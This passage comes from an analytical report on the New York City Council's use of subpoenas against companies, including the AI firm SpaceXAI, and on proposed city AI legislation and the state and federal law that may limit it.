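The 2005 case resembles the SpaceXAI dispute more closely. The Council had overridden Mayor Michael Bloomberg's veto to pass a law requiring schools to record bullying and train staff to stop it. Gay City News' *Showdown on Bullying Law* reported that his administration called the law illegal and refused to discuss it at a hearing.

DePinto missed the hearing on Monday, March 28. Eva Moskowitz, who chaired the education committee, said she would call a vote on a subpoena if the department didn't contact her within 48 hours. The department's top lawyer, Michael Best, replied that there was no point in testifying about a law the department wasn't carrying out, and that the Council was free to sue.

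The committee voted unanimously that Wednesday. Miller signed the subpoena, and the committee's lawyer delivered it to the department's offices by 11:15 a.m. He said DePinto could be jailed if she did not appear, but did not mention that the Council would first need a judge's help. Best was still refusing early that afternoon, but by the end of the day he had agreed that she would testify, according to The New York Sun's *Council Subpoenas Tweed on Bullying*.

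The threat of a subpoena had failed, but the subpoena itself worked within hours and without a lawsuit. It was also legally stronger than the one Menin sent to SpaceXAI because it had both a committee vote and the Speaker's signature.

The Council got much less from the hearing. Members and officials argued for more than an hour about the department's legal duties before DePinto described its existing discipline code and staff training, according to Gay City News' *Defiance on Bullying Law Continues*. Best told members that state law took priority over the Council's. The department still refused to carry out the anti-bullying law, The New York Sun's *Council Battles Education Dept. On Legal Ground* reported.

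### Was SpaceXAI really the first private target?

Covington wrote in January that Menin intended to subpoena private parties "for the first time", but did not list the Council's earlier subpoenas. The 2004 case comes closest to a counterexample. The four commission members had resigned before the Council summoned them, so they were arguably private citizens, and Raul Russi, one of the four, had a company that had recently signed a $25 million city contract. But the Council wanted to ask about a decision they had made as public officials, which is very different from asking a business about its product.

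Walmart would have been an obvious company to subpoena in 2011. Its executives refused to attend a hearing on how a Walmart store might affect the city's small businesses and complained that the Council was picking on them (Scheck 2011, *Walmart Execs Refuse to Attend City Council Hearing on Their Store*). The Council held the hearing without them. CityLand's *City Council considers impact of Wal-Mart* reports that a senior manager instead sent a letter that praised the jobs Walmart would create and pointed out that the hearing left out hundreds of large retailers already in the city.

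The Council had scheduled another hearing on Walmart for February 17, and the company had not decided whether to attend, according to Newsday's *No show Walmart takes the heat at NYC Council hearing*. None of these reports mentions a subpoena. Walmart skipped the earlier hearing even though it wanted to open stores in New York and had good reason to keep the Council happy.

Covington's claim therefore looks right for companies since 1990. It is less certain for the Council's whole history, because its committees were summoning witnesses decades before that and nobody seems to have published a full list. The Council was sensibly cautious to call the SpaceXAI subpoena its first "on record" against a private actor.

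### Why the Council holds back

In 2023 the police department skipped a hearing on its Strategic Response Group, a unit that polices large protests. The Council had rescheduled the hearing twice. The department said it couldn't provide expert witnesses because of a lawsuit over its conduct at the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. Several members, including leaders of the Progressive Caucus, wanted a subpoena, but Speaker Adrienne Adams never issued one.

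A former Council employee told City & State that the mayor's administration could respond to a subpoena with "a game of chicken". If it refused to comply, the Council would have to sue or back down. Backing down would show other agencies that they could ignore the next subpoena. Losing a lawsuit could limit the Council's power and make members more reluctant to use it again.

The former employee said, "You can't really lose a power you're not using." That is true in court, but witnesses notice when the Council never issues subpoenas. The police department missed a string of hearings that year and presumably didn't expect a subpoena.

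Some reasons for restraint are weaker when the witness is a company. The Speaker has to negotiate budgets and laws with the mayor, so a subpoena to a city agency can damage a relationship she needs. She has no such relationship with SpaceXAI. But the legal risk can be greater with an out-of-state company, which, unlike the city's police, can dispute a New York court's jurisdiction.

The immunity problem from 2004 could affect either kind of witness. If prosecutors were considering charges against a company's employee, forcing that employee to testify before the Council could make the case harder to prosecute.

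### Menin's threats before September

While Menin was running for Speaker, she criticized the Council for failing to "fully utilize its subpoena power" against bad corporate actors. In January she said it was "completely disrespectful" for city commissioners to miss hearings. But when the mayor's office skipped the hearing on second homes in August, Council Member Gale Brewer said members would send questions first and take "the next step" only if they didn't get answers.

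Menin had warned the month before, in July, that she might subpoena the Department of Education for contracts the Council had spent months waiting for. City & State doesn't say whether the department then handed them over, so it's unclear whether the threat worked.

Alex Camarda, an adviser at the government watchdog group Reinvent Albany, told the magazine that "even the threat of a subpoena can be more useful than the subpoena itself." He said the Council should use subpoenas only after exhausting its other options. But he wanted it to use its oversight powers more often, instead of passing laws that make agencies write reports.

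Camarda's two views are compatible. A threat lets the witness appear voluntarily and spares the Council a court test of its authority, so it makes sense to threaten first and issue a subpoena only if that fails. Menin followed roughly this order in September. But a threat is useful only if the witness believes it, so the Council probably has to issue a subpoena now and then.

### The university presidents

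On November 10, Menin called on the leaders of ten colleges and universities to testify under oath on December 8 about protecting students from sexual misconduct. *New York City Council asks Mnookin to testify on sexual violence response* (Leton, 2026) reported that Columbia said it was reviewing the invitation. *NYC Council looks for colleges to testify about sexual assault procedures* (Gonella, 2026) reported that the ten institutions had received 1,100 sexual assault complaints in 2024. Menin told Gonella that the hearing would help members decide what legislation was needed.

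Spokespeople for the ten schools did not immediately tell Gonella whether they would take part. By early December, leaders from all ten had confirmed that they would testify under oath, according to the New York City Council. They include Columbia's president, Jennifer Mnookin (Leton, 2026, *Mnookin to testify at New York City Council hearing on universities’ responses*). The coverage mentions no subpoena or threat of one.

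Menin got a much better response from the university presidents than from the AI companies, only one of which accepted her first invitation. The SpaceXAI dispute may have persuaded some of the presidents that refusing was pointless, but they also had other reasons to accept. Their universities operate in the city and deal with its government regularly, and a president who refused to discuss sexual assault would have looked terrible. The universities also had four weeks to prepare, while the AI companies had less than three.

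### The prediction markets

Menin's inquiry into prediction markets, where users bet on events such as elections and football games, began before the SpaceXAI dispute. In August she wrote to Kalshi, Polymarket, Coinbase and Gemini Titan to ask how they market themselves to New Yorkers, according to the New York City Council. One allegation was that Polymarket had used, or allowed, social media influencers to show fictitious winning bets. WNYC's *NYC Council is investigating prediction markets' marketing practices* reported that the companies had two weeks to answer.

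City & State wrote at the time that a subpoena could follow if the companies ignored the Council completely. Menin's spokesperson said only that the Council would consider "all appropriate tools". No later report describes an explicit threat or a subpoena.

The Council still obtained figures on users' losses. On November 24 it announced preliminary findings, including that Kalshi users aged 18 to 20 had net losses of $8.9 million (Tupikova, 2026, *NYC Council Says Kalshi Users Aged 18 to 20 Lost $8.9m*). Investigators also compared losses by individual and institutional accounts. They could hardly have done this without internal industry data, so at least one company probably cooperated, although the figures could also have come from another investigation.

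A week later, a State Supreme Court judge temporarily barred Kalshi from letting New Yorkers under 21 trade on sports, and referred to the Council's findings. The Council had influenced a court case before any executive testified. It might have had a similar effect with SpaceXAI if it had asked for figures on Grok's images before calling a hearing.

Three committees will hold the prediction-market hearing on December 14, and Menin has asked executives from several platforms to testify, according to The Riverdale Press's *City council findings on prediction markets* (2026). As of early December, neither the Council nor the press had reported which executives would attend.

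### Do threats work?

Responses are known for five recipients of an explicit subpoena threat. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testify without being served, while SpaceXAI and, in 2005, the education department held out. The threat therefore worked three times in five, but the three successes are closer to one case than to three, because Menin gave all three companies the same deadline and none would have wanted to be the only one missing.

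The education department and SpaceXAI, the two that held out when threatened with a subpoena, both testified before any judge ruled. This suggests that the Council can get a witness by persisting after a threat fails, at least when complying takes little effort. The department sent officials who could repeat its existing position, and SpaceXAI sent one manager.

These cases can't show how much difference a threat makes. All ten universities agreed without one, as far as anyone has reported, and some of the AI companies might also have attended if the Council had sent a second letter without a threat. Press coverage is probably a distorted sample too, since neither side has much reason to publicize a private threat that failed.

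They also can't show whether a threat would make a company that is determined to refuse hand over internal documents or send its chief executive. Kalshi may provide a better test. In October the New York State Gaming Commission had to ask a Manhattan court to make the company obey its subpoenas, according to CDC Gaming's *New York State Gaming Commission Asks Court to Force Kalshi to Obey* (2026). A company that resists subpoenas from a state gambling regulator is unlikely to comply just because a city council threatens to issue one. If Kalshi stays away on December 14, Menin will have to decide whether to subpoena it and, if it still refuses, whether to sue.

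## What can New York City require of AI companies beyond testimony?

New York City can subpoena an AI company to a hearing, but it needs a law to make the company change its product. The Council published a package of AI bills on September 25, none of which appears to have become law by early December. The city can regulate how businesses sell and use AI within its borders. It has much less power over how a company in another state builds and tests a model, and Menin's own bill relies most on that power.

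### Menin's validation bill

*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, lists ten bills tied to the October 5 hearing. One of them, Menin's Intro. 2602, would stop companies from marketing, selling or deploying an AI system in the city until an independent third party had validated it. Each system would also need a kill switch that lets a human shut it down, and breaches would cost $25,000, according to Stan.

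The argument for the bill is that AI companies decide for themselves what to test and which results are good enough. When Castillo Madrid told the Council that SpaceXAI was focused on safety, members had no independent test results to compare with her answer. Menin said after that hearing that "self-regulation is not enough," according to BKReader. She also told Fortune, "We obviously are not in any way looking to stifle innovation," as reported by Gioino (2026) in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*.

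Critics mostly object to the bill's breadth. Tomkowitz argues that the bill doesn't separate high-risk systems from low-risk ones and that the package's definitions could include ordinary customer service and productivity software. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) warns that a city-run permit system for every AI tool would hurt startups most.

The startup objection is strong because the bill could be hardest on the companies that pose the least danger. Validating a product costs money even if it has few customers, and SpaceXAI could spread that cost over far more users than a company with three employees could. A $25,000 penalty would also be a greater burden on the smaller company, unless the city counts each sale as a separate breach.

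The Council could fix this by limiting the bill to the most capable models and a short list of risky uses. Tomkowitz also wants to limit it to high-risk uses, but would replace mandatory approval with a "risk-based assessment and documentation framework". If companies did those assessments themselves, the bill would lose most of its purpose.

A validator also needs something specific to test. It could measure how often Grok refuses to make sexualized images of real people, but it can't certify that Grok is safe in general. Tomkowitz complains that several of the bills would make companies follow standards that nobody has written yet. The Council should settle at least the first few tests before it bans the sale of systems that haven't passed them.

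The kill switch requirement would be fairly easy to meet for a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers, since the company can already turn the chatbot off. It would be much harder to meet for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't shut down other people's copies. The Council would have to decide whether a user's ability to turn off their own copy is enough. If it isn't, the bill would effectively ban downloadable models in the city.

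### Paying whistleblowers

Menin's other main bill, Intro. 2605, would help the city enforce other laws by giving whistleblowers part of the fines or penalties recovered from AI companies that break them. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* described it as a pilot and the first program of its kind in the country.

Insiders can report things that outside testers would never find, such as Kim's claim about how few people worked on Grok's safety training. The best reason to pay them is that they can lose their careers for reporting.

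The federal program for securities whistleblowers pays 10% to 30% of what the government collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At those rates, one $25,000 penalty would earn a whistleblower between $2,500 and $7,500. Few AI engineers would risk their jobs for that, so a similar city program would need larger penalties, or penalties that add up over many violations.

The Chamber opposes the program because it expects speculative lawsuits. That concern would be much weaker if the city alone decided which cases to bring, since a baseless tip that the city ignored would do a company little harm. The Chamber supports another part of the package, which would protect employees and contractors who report public safety concerns in good faith. Those protections might help someone in Kim's position more than a bounty would, because he says the company fired him.

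### Banning AI depictions of officials

Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams introduced Intro. 504 in January, months before the hearings. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 504* (2026) summarizes how it would work:

1. An elected official or a candidate tells the owner of a generative AI system, in writing, that they don't authorize it to produce manipulated audio, photos or videos with their likeness.
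2. The owner must then put methods in place to stop users from generating that material.
3. An owner that violates the law commits a misdemeanor and can be fined up to $2,500 per depiction.
4. The official or candidate can also ask a court to prohibit the use of their image.

The bill doesn't apply to media processed by a third party that the owner can't control. Prosecutors would presumably handle the misdemeanor cases. Because the fine applies to each depiction, 1,000 images could cost a company $2.5 million, far more than a single breach of Menin's bill would.

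Williams says AI-generated images threaten public trust because they can show officials saying or doing things they never did. The bill protects only officials and candidates, so it could cover a sexualized image of Menin if she had sent SpaceXAI a notice, but not a similar image of a teenager in Queens, who would have far fewer ways to respond.

Intro. 504 also has a serious free-speech problem. Its summary doesn't limit the ban to sexual or deceptive material, so the ban could cover an obviously fake video that mocks the mayor, and the mayor could have it blocked. The US Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a public figure in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), and courts give political speech especially strong protection.

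The Council heard a similar warning in 2024, when the city's Campaign Finance Board testified on Intro. 293, an earlier Menin bill that would have banned sharing manipulated media about local candidates in the 60 days before a city election. The board supported the goal but said the draft might face First Amendment challenges like those against other states' laws, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 293* (2024).

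In 2025, a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive AI election content. Musk's social network X has sued Minnesota over a similar law.

Menin's current election bill is more cautious. According to the NYC Campaign Finance Board (2026), it would require candidates and outside groups that spend on local elections to make disclosures to the board. Courts usually accept disclosure rules more readily than bans.

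Intro. 504 would be easier to defend if it covered only sexualized images made without consent, and it would do more good if it protected everyone. *New York Assembly Bill A00235* (2025) addresses the same subject at the state level. A state law would spare companies a separate rule for each city, but a ban as broad as Williams's would face the same First Amendment objection.

### The rest of the package

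Tomkowitz's testimony doesn't match every bill number to a subject, so some of the pairings below are inferred from the Chamber's objections and from bill titles.

| Bill | Who would have to act | What it would do | Chamber's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2599 and 2603 | Businesses that use chatbots or AI advertising | Set chatbot and disclosure rules | Could affect routine software |
| 2600 | AI companies, as defendants | Let private parties sue | Opposes |
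| 2601 | Probably companies with city contracts, or the agencies that hire them | Require reports of AI safety incidents | Supports the goal, but wants time to verify facts |
| 2604 and 2606 | City emergency planners, and employers | Create an AI emergency plan and protect workers who report dangers | Generally supports |
| 161 | City agencies | Require reports on how algorithmic tools affect city employees | No specific objection |

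The bill numbers in the 2600s appear to be temporary file numbers, which makes the bills hard to look up. intro.nyc's *Recent Legislation Changes* shows that the Council's formal numbers had reached only 1202 by late November. Two formally introduced bills closely match the package. Intro. 1109, by Kamillah Hanks, covers AI safety incidents concerning city contracts, and Intro. 1119, by Chi Ossé, would create an emergency response plan for AI models.

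### What the witnesses said about the bills

Menin had asked the companies for their views on the legislation, but their reported answers on October 5 were mostly about risk and legal liability, not particular bills. *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (McDonough, 2026) describes their performance as unimpressive. The Chamber's testimony states business objections more clearly, but it doesn't show what Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI thinks of each bill.

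Industry leaders' general support for regulation doesn't answer that question either, because a company can sincerely want national AI rules and still oppose a city permit. The Council should ask all five companies to say in writing which bills they support and what changes would lead them to support the others.

The privacy group EPIC also testified on October 5 and urged the Council to address AI harms that already affect New Yorkers, which is where a city has the most authority.

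### Where the bills stand

On November 29, the Committee of the Whole "laid over" Intro. 504, meaning it postponed a decision. The Council's log shows no action between October 30 and November 24 on any bill clearly identifiable as part of the package. As of December 1, intro.nyc's *Jennifer Gutiérrez*, which tracks the bills she has sponsored, did not mark Intro. 161, 504 or 1109 as enacted. Intro. 1119 had not been enacted as of November 23, according to intro.nyc's *Gale A. Brewer*.

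The full Council was due to meet on December 3. A late-November calendar from intro.nyc listed another meeting on December 17, but no further committee session on the package before either date. A vote on December 3 was therefore unlikely, though committees can add items at short notice. Any bill passed that day would still have gone to Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who has 30 days to sign or veto it.

The Council can pass technology bills. On November 12 it passed Menin's ban on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge people different prices. The bill was awaiting the mayor's action on December 1. It regulates what businesses charge New Yorkers, which is a much more familiar subject for a city than AI model testing.

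### Home rule and the RAISE Act

New York State's constitution and Municipal Home Rule Law let the city pass local laws for the safety, health and well-being of people within it. This power, known as home rule, is broad enough to cover many AI harms. But local laws must be consistent with the state constitution and general state laws.

State law can displace a city law in two main ways. The city law may conflict directly with state law, for example by banning something the state specifically permits. Or the state may have reserved the whole subject for itself, either by saying so or by regulating it so thoroughly that it leaves no room for local rules.

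The biggest potential obstacle is the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. It requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. SpaceXAI is almost certainly large enough to be covered. Menin's bill would regulate some of the same companies for some of the same reasons.

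What the city can require depends mostly on the wording of the amended RAISE Act. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the act's duties were in addition to those under other laws, which would help the city. But later changes brought the act closer to California's frontier AI law, which expressly overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If the amended act has a similar clause, Menin's bill probably can't regulate how frontier developers handle those risks, though it might still cover other AI products and harms such as sexualized images.

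Tomkowitz's testimony is weak evidence that there is no such clause. He cites the RAISE Act as a reason to ask whether the city's bills are necessary, but doesn't argue that it forbids them. A business group would have had good reason to mention a clause like California's, but it may have preferred to argue about policy and leave the legal objections for court.

If the RAISE Act doesn't expressly override local laws, a recent precedent helps the city. In *Glen Oaks Village Owners v. City of New York* (2025), New York's highest court rejected building owners' argument that the state's climate act prevented the city from limiting emissions from large buildings. The climate act set broad goals and expressly preserved the duty to follow local laws. The RAISE Act regulates particular companies in more detail, so the argument that it displaces city rules is somewhat stronger.

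State legislators are also working on outside checks through a bill, introduced in July, that would add third-party verification of AI developers' compliance with the state's transparency and safety requirements (New York State Assembly, 2026). If it passes, the city will find it harder to justify a second, different check on the same developers. Menin could avoid this problem by accepting the state's verification as proof of compliance and limiting the city's own tests to what the state doesn't cover.

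### Federal efforts to override local rules

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state and local AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them.

An executive order can't cancel a city law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In late October 2026, Tomkowitz still described federal policymakers as considering how to govern AI, which suggests that Congress had not settled the question. If Congress passes a broad override of state AI laws, cities will probably lose their AI rules too. The 2025 House proposal explicitly named local governments, and it would make little sense to stop the state from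 regulating AI but let New York City do so.

### Regulating a product built elsewhere

Home rule covers people and property in the city, so the Council can't simply tell engineers in California how to train Grok, but it can set conditions on selling Grok to New Yorkers. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all of the pork came from other states. Menin's bill similarly applies to systems sold or deployed in the city.

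A court can reject a local rule whose burden on trade between states is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A company might have to change a model for the whole country to satisfy one city, and the city would need to show how requiring a separate validation benefits New Yorkers. Showing this would be fairly easy for sexualized images but much harder for the risk of human extinction.

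Checking compliance would also be difficult. City inspectors can't enter a data center in another state to test a kill switch, so they would have to rely on documents and outside validators. They could test Grok's answers from New York, which is another reason to start with requirements on how the product affects users.

New York has already tried regulating private companies' use of AI. Local Law 144 of 2021 was the country's first law to cover automated hiring tools, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). It requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using such a tool for jobs in the city. Because the law applies to employers, the city doesn't need to control how a distant developer builds its software.

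The law also shows that enforcement can be difficult. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. If the city struggles to check whether employers have posted an audit, it isn't ready to supervise the validation of every AI system sold in the city.

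The city has more control over AI companies when it is their customer. The New York City Council says it passed AI rules for city agencies in November 2025, including a Menin bill that requires standards for how agencies develop, buy and use AI that affects the public. A contract can require test results, incident reports and a shutdown procedure. But a company that dislikes the terms can decline the work, so contracts give the city no leverage over SpaceXAI unless the company wants its business.

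Existing consumer protection law may be more useful against SpaceXAI. The city can already act against businesses that deceive consumers. If a company tells New Yorkers that its chatbot can't make sexualized images of real people and the chatbot still does, the city could investigate without a new AI law. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes a bill by Julie Won that would create an AI oversight office in the city's consumer agency to take complaints and recommend enforcement. The bill is still in committee but would probably be easier to defend in court than Menin's validation bill.

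### Could weak lawmaking power weaken the next subpoena?

Menin tied her subpoena to possible legislation, so an AI company could argue that the Council has no reason to question anyone about a subject that state or federal law prevents it from regulating.

Cases about Congress support the argument. In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1881), the US Supreme Court ruled that the House could not force a witness to answer questions about a private real-estate partnership, partly because the inquiry could not lead to valid legislation. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Court said that Congress can investigate only subjects on which it might legislate or spend money. In his 1939 ruling on the Council's subpoenas, Rosenman also treated the power to investigate as part of the power to make laws, so the same limit could apply to a city.

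No New York court appears to have canceled a city council's subpoena for this reason. The 1940 civil service case came closest, and the Council won because it could still pass laws on related matters. The Binghamton ruling was about who could issue the subpoenas, not which subjects the city could legislate on.

In *Connecticut Indemnity Co. v. Superior Court* (2000), the California Supreme Court also sided with a city, upholding subpoenas that Lodi had sent to insurance companies during an inquiry into polluted groundwater. The court required a valid legislative purpose, so a city with no power to act could fail that test. The ruling doesn't bind New York judges, but it shows that a city can use its lawmaking role to get information from private companies.

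A company would have trouble using preemption to avoid testifying altogether. The Council can ask questions before it finishes a bill, and testimony may help it write one that state law allows. Even if the RAISE Act blocked every city rule on catastrophic risk, members could still ask about consumer protection and the city's own use of AI.

The Council could also justify the subpoena by saying that it was deciding whether to ask the state or federal government to change the law. It regularly considers resolutions that do this, and testimony could inform one about frontier AI. It is much less certain that a judge would accept a resolution as the only reason for a subpoena, since a resolution doesn't bind anyone.

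A judge might well refuse to enforce a subpoena that demanded only SpaceXAI's records on catastrophic risk if state law clearly reserved that subject for Albany. A judge would be much less likely to reject a demand for records on how Grok handles images of New Yorkers, because it would relate to laws the city can still pass and to some it already has.
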